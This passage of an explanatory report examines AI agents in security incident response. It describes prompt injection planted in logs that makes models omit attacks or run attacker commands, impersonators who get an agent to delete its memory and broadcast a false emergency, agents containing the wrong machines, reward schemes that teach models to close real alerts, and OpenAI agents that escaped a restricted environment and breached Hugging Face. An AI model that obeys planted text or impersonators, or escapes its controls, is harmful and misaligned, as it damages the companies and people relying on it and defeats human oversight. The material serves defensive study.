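6. DeepFaith splits the report into single claims and looks for a match for each one in the evidence. If too few claims match, the model writes the report again.

The last step divides the number of supported claims in a report by the total number of claims, and the system accepts any report that scores at least 0.8. A report with 12 claims passes if 10 have support, which gives a score of 0.83, the same score as the example that Phan and colleagues work through. A responder could then act on one of the two unsupported claims.

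DeepFaith's average score was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same model without these steps. In a set of 200 reports, the rate of invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%, and errors in the timing or order of events fell from 25.8% to 11.2%. Fixed templates had a slightly lower rate of invented events, 5.2%, but they often left out important evidence. Their average on the main score, 0.72, was surprisingly low given that they copy the evidence fields directly, so the matching step may give wrong results for some claims.

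The main tests used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. Four smaller and mostly newer models scored between 0.84 and 0.90, but none dates from 2026. A current model would probably invent less even without DeepFaith, so DeepFaith would have less to improve.

"Supported" here means only that a claim matches what the detection system produced, so a better model would not fix errors in that evidence. If a machine sends no logs, the system may not detect that the intruder reached it, and a report that only one machine is affected will count as supported. A report that repeats the system's mistake about the stage of the attack will too. The evidence records which defensive action the system chose but has no separate field for whether it worked, so a false report that the action was completed could also count as supported.

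The score also ignores omissions, because it counts only claims in the report. A report consisting of one true sentence would score a perfect 1.0. Phan and colleagues measured missing evidence separately, but it does not trigger a rewrite.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than invented details. A reader can look up an invented host name or time, but to notice an omission they have to know what the report should have contained, which is often what they are reading it to find out.

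AI reviewers have the same difficulty, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made pairs of AI-written notes of medical consultations that differed by one error, and asked models to score each note against the record of the conversation. Guessing would give the faulty note the lower score in half the pairs. Eight reviewer designs did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

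Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not help much. The model did better when it first listed the facts from the conversation and then checked the note for each one, which replaced a vague question about what was missing with a series of specific ones. Even so, the better of the two versions found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes.

This evidence comes from medical notes, not incident reports, and people may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But an on-call engineer who has only the status update is in a worse position to spot omissions than a reviewer with the full record. The engineer could still use the list method by asking about every machine and account the intruder might have reached.

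### What analysts need from a report

Readers can spot some gaps in a report by checking it against a list of what it should contain. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) provides such a list, based on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners at eight organisations. The practitioners wanted a clear conclusion that they could grasp quickly, followed by specific next actions in order of priority. They also wanted the report to explain the effect on customers or the business in terms that suit the reader's role.

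For analysts, a report should be accurate, state its assumptions and limits, and use local knowledge, such as what each machine is for. An agent without that knowledge may report approved maintenance as an attack, or treat a payment server as an ordinary one. Under the guidelines, the report should also give the evidence, the methods of investigation, the current status of the analysis and anything that someone still needs to confirm.

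One of the criteria is how persuasive the conclusion is. Persuasiveness is a reasonable criterion for a human expert who has to convince a manager, but a language model can write a persuasive conclusion from very little evidence. A team that judges agents' reports should give more weight to whether they are accurate and state their limits.

Okada and colleagues had full analysis reports in mind, and an update at 02:40 has to be much shorter. It can still meet most of the criteria:

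> This is probably a SEV-1 incident. An intruder is using an administrator account that can reach customers' payment data, according to the sign-in log from 02:05 to 02:38. The next steps are to disable the account by hand, because the agent's command failed at 02:31, and then to isolate the second laptop. The first laptop is off the network. Nobody knows how the intruder got in, and nobody has searched the email logs. Payments worked at 02:20, but nobody has checked them since.

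This version is about twice as long as the original, but it tells the engineer what to do first and which statements might be out of date. An agent that had never found the second laptop could not have mentioned it, but it could have listed the machines it had searched. An engineer who knew the network might then have noticed that one was missing.

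## How can an attacker forge or distort an agent's messages?

An attacker can change what an AI agent reports without breaking into it, because the agent writes its updates from telemetry such as security logs, and outsiders choose much of the text in those logs. In one 2026 experiment, text planted in log entries made a model leave out or play down the attack in up to 96% of its summaries. An attacker can also pose as someone the agent obeys, take over the agent's account, or enter the chat channel where people read its messages.

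In the payments example, a model turns sign-in logs into an update, and the agent posts the update in a chat channel, where the on-call engineer reads it. An intruder could interfere with that message in four places:

| Where | What the intruder needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The data the agent reads | A way to send traffic that the company records | The agent describes the intruder's sign-ins as approved maintenance |
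| The identity the agent trusts | A way to message the agent under a trusted person's name | The agent sends all staff to a false password page |
| The agent's account | The agent's credential, or control of the machine it runs on | The intruder posts "contained" in the agent's name |
| The channel | Access to one employee's account | The intruder reads the response plan and posts false updates |

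Checking the sender would expose a false update posted from an employee's account, but in the other three cases the message comes from the agent's own account.

### Why logs contain an attacker's words

A web server records what visitors send it, including the pages they request, their browser's description of itself and any username they type. An attacker who tries to sign in with an invented username puts that name in the log, even if the attempt fails. Cloud storage is similar, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), because whoever writes or requests a file chooses its name. The provider has to keep such text unchanged because it may be evidence of the attack. Decoys, which are fake files or machines that defenders set up to attract intruders, make the problem worse because an intruder who can write to one can expect a defender to read the result.

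A language model receives the log and its own instructions as plain text in the same input, so it may follow text in the log as if its operator had written it, even when a person would usually recognize that text as just a strange username. This attack is called prompt injection. Normally the attacker has to put the text in a web page or document and hope that an agent opens it. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that security logs remove this difficulty. One request to a public website can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it, and the attacker needs no account.

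Outsiders can write some fields in a server log, such as usernames and requested pages, but the server adds others, such as the time and the error code. An agent's statement is harder to distort if it relies on the fields the server adds, but a reader can only check this if the agent lists the fields it used.

### Effects on summaries and verdicts

Pandey and Bhujang gave artificial log entries to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and asked it to classify an entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. They used 200 entries for each combination of task, attack and defence, and 120 of each 200 recorded malicious activity. In every malicious entry they planted text in one of four styles: a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, a message claiming to come from the security team, an imitation of the log's structure, or text that looked like encoded data.

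The researchers ran each attack against an undefended model and three defences. The first defence marks every field as untrusted data. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and the third combines the marking with a fixed set of answers that the model must choose from. The table gives the success rate of the most effective style in each case, because a real attacker would use whichever works best.

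| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang's averages across the four styles look much better, at 27% with no defence and 12% with fixed answers, because direct orders and encoded-looking text rarely worked. Fixed answers have the best average, but on classification the most effective attack succeeded against them about twice as often as against marking alone.

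In the 96% case, the damaged summaries left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. Damaged summaries seldom called an attack harmless outright, so a monitor that searched for an explicit all-clear would have missed nearly all of them. Poor summarising does not explain the result, because encoded-looking text had no effect on the same task. An attacker can therefore deliberately cause omissions, the errors that readers and AI reviewers find hardest to notice.

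The model handled one entry at a time, whereas a real incident summary may draw on thousands. Other entries could expose an attack that one entry hides, or the attacker could plant text in many of them. Pandey and Bhujang tested neither possibility and studied only one model, which had no tools.

### A false cause with a matching fix

A message can also mislead by giving the wrong explanation for a real fault. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and propose or carry out repairs. Their attacker was an outsider who could use only the public website and knew nothing about the agent. The attacker planted text that gave a plausible cause for the errors in the log and suggested a repair that would weaken security, such as reverting to a software version with known flaws.

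The attacker's failed requests put the false explanation in the telemetry, and there were enough of them to trigger the alert that started the agent. The agent was therefore investigating an incident that the attacker had staged.

The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs and two models. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of trials, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The attack worked in 11 of 15 trials on agents that ran on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert.

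Agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version number of the company's web server and included it in the false diagnosis. An engineer who checked the number would have found it correct. The number did not support the diagnosis, but it made the message look like the result of a careful investigation.

Cruder attacks failed in two studies. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injections on the configuration that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. Direct orders never worked in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, although their simulation, based on earlier published results, predicted 92% success. A team that tests its agent only with well-known injection phrases may therefore conclude that the agent is safe when a plausible false explanation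 would still work.

### Planted commands

An agent that can change settings may act on planted text before anyone reads its report. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested this on eight models with 32 planted texts and 10 harmless controls in five kinds of cloud log. The models had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted every command. Shah tried each text five times under three sets of instructions: investigate and fix problems, report without fixing anything, or carry out any fix directly.

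| Model | Ran the planted command when told to investigate and fix | Ran it when told only to report | Recognised the planted text when told to investigate and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21.3% |
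| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 71.9% |

Telling the agent to only report was very effective for every model except Llama. But the test counted only commands, so it would have missed an agent that obeyed the instruction but copied the planted fix into its report as a recommendation. An engineer could then have carried out that fix. Pasquini and colleagues counted such recommendations as successes for the attacker, which is one reason their rates are higher.

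Six of the texts contained commands that would have let an outsider run software on the company's machines. GPT-4o ran these commands in 22 of 30 trials when Shah told it to investigate and fix, and in 28 when the instruction was to carry out fixes directly. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran any of the commands under any instruction.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from doing something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran another command that the test classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in 16% of attack trials, and in more than half of those trials it ran the planted command. It also ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so it sometimes took risky steps without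 any attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro once noticed that a planted command was suspicious, removed the most obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

Low success rates offer limited protection because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attack that worked 8.8% of the time would have about a 60% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Attempts are probably not independent, since some texts work better than others, but an attacker who finds an effective text can reuse it. Shah wrote the texts by hand and gave the agents broader tools than many companies would allow. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may resist better.

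### Detecting planted text or removing it

Commercial detectors caught almost none of these attacks. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 texts and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's detector does not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it could not have caught any. All the detectors that scanned the logs recognised the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Pasquini and colleagues also tested Microsoft's product and one from Meta, and their attack evaded both every time. A research system called DataSentinel did best, but the attack still evaded it 85% of the time.

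Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a defence, AIOpsShield, that does not need to recognise an attack:

1. Before anyone deploys the agent, a program sends a harmless marker through every input of the application that it can find.
2. The program searches the telemetry for the marker, which reveals the fields that outsiders can write.
3. A language model writes a template for each type of affected record. The researchers advise people to check the templates.
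4. During an incident, AIOpsShield replaces outsiders' text in those fields with a neutral label, such as a numbered user, before the agent reads it.

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username appears in fifty failed sign-ins. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary tasks with the defence and 18 without it.

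Those tasks involved faults such as wrong port settings, where text from outsiders rarely matters, but during a security breach that text is often the evidence. If someone attacks a database through a URL, AIOpsShield might replace the part of the URL that identifies the attack. People can still read the original log, but the agent would have to classify the entry without its most useful field. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, but they did not test the defence on security investigations.

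AIOpsShield also misses any field that the first step fails to find, and it does not protect other sources that the agent reads. To keep the evidence visible, Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the specific fields behind any verdict that an entry is harmless. An engineer could then see when a verdict rests on a username the attacker typed. They have not tested this measure.

### How a false claim loses its source

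Planted text may also outlast the log entry that contained it, because agents condense long records and save notes for later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how a claim can lose its source in this process. It cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the saved note kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far the agent should trust its source.

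During a breach, "an unknown caller says finance approved the shutdown" could become "finance approved the shutdown" in the handover report, and the next shift would have no reason to question it. In the tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, storing each note with a label recording its source's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that had resulted from this error.

An attacker can forge a source label if it is only text. In one cited study, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The software around the model therefore has to attach the label when a tool returns data, and the model must not be able to change it.

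An attacker can also influence an agent by editing documents it trusts. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a set of rules and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher later added instructions to the rules, and Ash followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted. Response agents that plan from procedures and knowledge articles would face the same danger if an intruder could edit those pages.

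### False owners and false emergencies

An attacker who can talk to an agent may be able to manipulate it without planting anything. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and it refused. The researcher then changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

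The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation that had made it suspicious, and it did not check the ID again, so it accepted the researcher as Chris. It complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. Those instructions would carry over to new channels, but the ID would work only on that chat platform.

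A response agent might easily face the same situation, because people open new channels for each incident and staff from other teams join under names the agent has never seen. If the agent recognises its incident commander by display name, anyone who can change their own display name to match the commander's can give it orders.

In a later experiment, a researcher again posed as Chris and told Ash about a made-up emergency in which a named person was trying to harm Chris and many others. The researcher told Ash to warn all its contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and some people beyond it, and within minutes several recipients wrote to ask about the message. Only an unrelated account suspension kept Ash from posting on Moltbook.

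The warning came from Ash's real email account, so a recipient who verified the sender would have found nothing wrong. Ash had treated the impostor's claim as permission to broadcast, much as one of OpenAI's agents treated a "GO" from another agent as authorisation. Recipients could have learned the truth by contacting Chris directly. The study's cases, including these, don't show how often such attacks succeed. Some of the researchers' attempts failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

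*T-MAP* (2026) used an automated search for harmful requests. When the search targeted an agent on Slack, the agent completed the harmful action for 64.1% of the final prompts. Possible harms on Slack include phishing messages to staff.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An attacker can also take over a company's own AI tools. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used an employee's infected computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to launch the theft. In a statement in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques.

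Neither account explains how the tool gave the attackers control. It may have run commands for them or sent messages that the engineers trusted, and each would need different defences. The theft is therefore evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder spread, but not that anyone believed a forged message. In its preliminary findings, Binance did not conclude that AI made the transfers, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026). Binance says it has since rebuilt its internal AI tools.

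### Intruders in the response channel

Some intruders follow the response from inside the company's own chat system. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describe this in *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory they updated with foreign partners in July 2025. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks. Once inside, its members often search Slack, Microsoft Teams and company email for discussion of their intrusion. They also frequently join the calls on which staff plan the response, probably to learn how the security team is looking for them and to prepare new ways in.

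The 2025 update adds that members sometimes create new identities in the company's systems for this purpose and support them with fake social media profiles. A stranger on a response call may therefore have a valid company account and a convincing online history. An unfamiliar name attracts little attention in an emergency that brings in lawyers, contractors and other teams.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Maritime Cyber Alert 04 25* (2025) repeats the warning about Slack and Teams, but it cites the FBI and CISA advisory, so it is not separate evidence. The FBI and CISA do not say how many incident responses the group has infiltrated. They describe members reading and listening, but do not mention false status updates or orders to AI agents. Someone who controls an employee's account could try to send either without further access.

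A good status update is especially useful to an intruder. An intruder in the channel would learn from the improved 02:40 message in the payments example that the administrator account still worked and which laptop to leave first. Making the update vaguer would also make it less useful to the engineer, so it is better to post it where the intruder cannot read it, such as in an out-of-band channel.

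An intruder who can write in the channel can feed false information to any agent that reads it. For example, the intruder might use an employee's account to say that the new administrator sign-ins are approved maintenance. The agent may repeat this in its next update, and the engineer may think that two sources agree when both statements come from the intruder.

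## When should a responder act before a message is verified?

A responder should act before checking a message when acting wrongly would probably do less damage than a real intruder could do during the check. Isolating one laptop often meets that condition, while shutting down a payment service seldom does. Acting fast doesn't guarantee a better result, though. In a simulation from November 2026, automatic response was about three times as fast as human review but contained only about half as many attacks.

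### How likely an alert is to be real

Suppose that a monitoring agent examines 10,000 cases of unusual activity, and 1% of them are attacks. The agent raises an alert for 95% of attacks and for 5% of harmless cases. That makes 95 alerts about the 100 attacks and 495 alerts about the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(attack | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

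The chance that an alert is real depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all cases that are attacks) and on how often the agent raises false alarms. The 95% is a different figure, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 16% |
| The agent catches every attack | 17% |
| The agent raises alerts for 0.5% of harmless cases instead of 5% | 66% |
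| Attacks make up 0.1% of cases | 2% |
| Attacks make up 10% of cases | 68% |

The last row could describe a company that has already confirmed an intruder in its network. Its security team may need to act immediately on an alert that it would otherwise check first.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and it persists. Canale (2026) found in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* that simple detection rules caught 73% of simulated attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

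An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the calculation. Canale trained several small models to sort alerts, and they reported 0.9 confidence in every answer, right or wrong, because every training example contained that number.

Further evidence can change the estimate quickly. If a second detector has the same error rates as the agent and makes unrelated mistakes, an alert that both raise is real about 78% of the time.

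### The costs of acting, checking and ignoring

A responder who receives an alert can act now, check first or ignore it. Each option has an expected loss, meaning its average loss over many similar alerts. Let *p* be the probability that the reported attack is real.

| Option | Expected cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | (1 − *p*)*C* | *C* is the cost of a wrongful action, which the company pays if there is no attack |
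| Check first | *pD* + *k* | *D* is the loss to a real intruder during the check, and *k* is the effort of checking |
| Ignore | *pL* | *L* is the loss to a real intruder if nobody does anything |

*D* and *L* include only losses that immediate action would have prevented. The formulas also assume that the check always gives the right answer.

In the payments example, an agent reported at 02:10 that an intruder had an administrator credential. Suppose the on-call engineer had to decide whether to isolate a laptop and whether to shut down the payment servers. Take *p* = 0.16 from the calculation above and, in thousands of dollars, *L* = 50, *D* = 30 and *k* = 0.2. These figures are invented to show the method.

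| Step | Act now | Check first | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop (*C* = 5) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Shut down payments (*C* = 500) | 420 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The engineer should isolate the laptop immediately, but check the message before touching the payment servers. Acting is better than checking when *p* is greater than (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *D*), which is 14% for the laptop and 94% for the payment servers. Checking is better than ignoring the message when *p* is greater than *k* / (*L* − *D*), or 1%.

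The result for the laptop is close. If the engineer could check twice as fast and the loss during the check fell to 15, the expected loss from checking would be only 2.6, and checking would be the better choice. A team that can check quickly therefore has less reason to act on unverified messages.

The formula leaves out the cost of shutting down the payment servers when the attack is real. Customers cannot pay during a shutdown whether or not there is an intruder, so even after the engineer confirmed the attack, a shutdown would cost about 500 to prevent a loss of 50. Checking is still worthwhile because it helps the engineer decide whether to take a smaller step, such as revoking the credential.

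An immediate shutdown makes sense only if the intruder could do much more damage. With *L* = 5,000 and *D* = 3,000, it would have an expected cost of 420, compared with 480 for checking first, so a rule that payment servers always need a check would be wrong.

Drastic actions also need a very reliable check. Suppose the check wrongly confirms 2% of harmless cases and the engineer then shuts down payments. With the original figures, this adds 0.84 × 0.02 × 500 = 8.4 to the expected loss from checking first. The total rises to 13.4, which is more than the expected loss from ignoring the alert.

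### Uncertain costs and reversible steps

Engineers rarely know these costs exactly. The formulas need only averages, but a typical case can be far from the average. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs 2 for nine laptops out of ten, and 50 for the tenth, which controls something important. The average is 6.8, so isolating an unidentified laptop has an expected cost of 5.7, and the engineer should check first.

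Looking up who uses the laptop would be better still. The engineer could isolate an ordinary laptop at once, for an expected loss of 1.7, and check first only if the laptop is important. The average loss would fall to about 2.0 per alert. The engineer would learn from the lookup how much harm a mistake would do, though nothing about the attack. A company can record who uses each laptop before any incident.

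The harm from a mistaken step also depends on how long the step lasts. An engineer who isolates a laptop and then checks the alert can reconnect it as soon as the alarm proves false, so the employee loses only the time the check took. In July 2026, OpenAI described a similar approach for its long-running agents, in which a monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if nothing was wrong.

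Some steps are easier to undo than their effects. Engineers can restart a payment server that they shut down, but some customers will already have bought elsewhere. Deleting an account or wiping a machine may destroy evidence as well as work. Before approving a step labeled "isolate" in the agent's message, the engineer needs to know whether the agent's tool would actually wipe the machine.

### Attackers who want the team to respond

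An attacker can also trigger false alarms deliberately. Suppose one adds 500 false alerts, indistinguishable from the others, to the 590 in the first example. The chance that an alert is real falls from 16% to 9%. Isolating a laptop now has an expected cost of $4,600, and checking costs $2,800, so the team should switch to checking first. If it keeps isolating laptops automatically, the 500 staged alerts alone will cost it $2.5 million.

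An attacker who knows that a certain alert shuts down payments can try to trigger it. When a company automates a response, it should consider the most damaging mistake an outsider could cause, as well as the average one. A low rate of false alarms in the past offers little protection, because nobody was trying to trigger them then.

### Agents that contain the wrong machines

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) expects attackers to plant text that provokes wrongful containment, and builds a simulated environment to test whether agents avoid this mistake. An AI agent plays the defender and normally has 15 steps. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate machines, block web domains, reset user accounts and submit a report.

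A second model plays an attacker who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to copy it out. The attack continues while the defender investigates, and every scenario includes planted instructions. Barnes scores containment by the defender's actions, regardless of what it writes in its report.

The main measure of checking is the *evidence-gated action rate*, which is the share of an agent's containment actions that it took after fetching trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates four machines but first fetches such evidence about only one of them, its rate is 25%.

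Barnes ran 40 scenarios with each of four models.

| Model | Scenarios with any containment | Scenarios with a wrongful containment | Evidence-gated action rate | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took containment actions against unrelated machines, domains or accounts. They took a little over four of these wrongful actions for every ten correct ones. An engineer who confirmed that the agent was right about the attack could still approve containing the wrong machines.

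Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longest and had the fewest scenarios with a wrongful action. But much of the difference in wrongful actions comes from its acting less often. It took no containment action in 15 scenarios, although each contained a real attack. In the 25 scenarios where it did act, it contained something wrongly in 18 (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2 and 83% for GPT-5.2.

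A longer wait did not necessarily mean more checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took more than twice as many steps as GPT-5.2 before its first containment, but its evidence-gated action rate was almost the same. Extra time helps only if the agent uses it to check the machine it is about to isolate.

An agent trained on OpenSec's scoring would not learn this restraint. It gains 1 point for each correct containment and loses 0.5 for each wrongful one, up to a limit, so acting raises the score on average whenever the target has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Barnes does not deduct points for failing to contain the attack, but plans to add that penalty at a later stage of training. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07, higher than the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.37, and Barnes warns against using the total score alone to decide whether an agent is ready for use.

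Planted instructions that fitted the incident succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, while obvious orders succeeded at most 7% of the time. Barnes counted a success when an agent used a detail, such as a machine's name, that appeared only in the planted text. In some of these cases the agent may only have searched for the detail, so the figures do not measure how often an attacker could cause a machine to be wrongly isolated.

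OpenSec tests whether agents choose the right target during a real attack, but not how they respond when there is no attack, which is the more common situation at most companies. The four models are also older than the current generation, and Barnes did not test human analysts for comparison.

### Why faster automation contained fewer attacks

Canale's simulation also covers the decision to close alerts that seem harmless. The simulated company has 200 employees and systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. In a test with 73 attacks, software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model classified each alert as malicious, harmless or in need of review.

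Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the target immediately if the verdict was "malicious" with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the verdict was "harmless", and left the rest for a person to review.

| | Human review | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
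| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Neither policy could contain more than 39 attacks, because the detection software missed the other 34. Human reviewers contained most of those 39. Under the automatic policy, the language model also closed alerts about real attacks. Canale tested two models as filters on the same alerts. One closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and the other did so for 17.

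That left 22 or 27 attacks, depending on the model, that the automatic policy could act on. It contained 17 of them. Canale does not state which model supplied the verdicts or what happened to the remaining attacks.

The median containment times make automation look better than it was, because they cover only the attacks that each policy contained. Under the automatic policy, more than half of the 39 detected attacks were never contained.

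Isolating machines automatically made the response fast, but the attacks were missed when alerts were closed automatically. A company could automate isolation and let people decide which alerts to close. Canale did not test that combination in the response simulation, but did test a design that limits which alerts a model can close. Fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it is at least 90% confident.

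With this limit, Gemini 4 removed about two-thirds of the false alarms. In three simulated periods, it missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, but it missed four in three further periods. The limit cannot help with attacks that never produce an alert. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back when tuning the detection rules.

A model can also learn a bad threshold for closing alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if the attack was real and 0 otherwise. If *p* is the chance of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. In the payments example, ignoring an alert is cheapest only when *p* is below 1%.

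Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. After training, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. The reward may explain the increase, but Canale could not confirm this, and a penalty five times as large gave mixed results.

The automatic policy isolated 16 targets a day, and two of them were harmless, such as an engineer working on an incident. Requiring 95% confidence reduced this to 1.3 harmless targets out of 14. These error rates look low partly because the simulated company faces dozens of attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the automatic policy would still isolate two harmless targets a day, but only about one harmful target a week.

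The simulation may also overstate how well human review works. Canale describes a delay for the simulated reviewers but no mistakes, and real analysts who read 76 alerts a day would make some. The evidence supports Canale's narrower recommendation to automate only high-confidence actions that would do little damage if wrong.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that favours stopping when responders are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch agents during training and tests. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building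 a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate incidents, uses the opposite default. When judging an agent's evidence, it assumes that no security activity occurred unless concrete evidence shows otherwise. That is reasonable for a benchmark, because no intruder gets further during the judging, but OpenAI's responders may have to decide while an agent is still breaking into a system.

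The rule makes sense only if pausing does much less harm than letting a real attack continue. Suppose that after 30 minutes the responders are 95% sure that an alert is false, but cannot prove it. Under the rule, they would still pause because of the remaining 5% chance of an attack. Ignoring the small effort of checking, this is worthwhile only if further delay during a real attack would do at least 19 times as much harm as pausing for a false alert. If they are 99% sure, the delay would have to do at least 99 times as much harm.

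Those ratios are plausible for a research run that serves no customers and might be attacking another company. They are much less plausible for the payments company, where a wrongful shutdown costs $500,000. There, a 5% chance of an attack would justify a shutdown only if further delay could cost at least $9.5 million.

The deadline also limits the damage that can happen during a check. OpenAI later replayed the records of the July intrusion through its improved monitors. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Responders could have spent the full half hour checking the alert and still had more than a day to stop the agents. A faster attack would leave less time, and OpenAI's longer-term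 goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

It is less certain that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to the company's agents but advised that the evaluation could continue. The alert was true, so they could not correctly have dismissed it as a false positive. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, which might not have included a port sweep. Responders might also have mislabelled the alert as false because they considered the activity normal. The instructions need to distinguish alerts about activity that did not happen from alerts about real activity that responders consider acceptable.

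The total time lost to the rule depends on how many severe alerts are false. Two wrongful one-hour pauses a day would take up 8% of a training run's time. OpenAI tries to reduce false pages by screening activity in stages, with four automated layers before the human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Each layer should make the alerts that reach a responder more likely to be real, but the improvement will be smaller if the layers make the same mistakes about the same records.

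Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and reported great cost and delay to its research. One large training run restarted on 28 August, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, but restarting it did not recover the lost time. These longer pauses followed a confirmed breach, so they are weak evidence of how much money or time a company would lose by pausing a single run after a doubtful alert.

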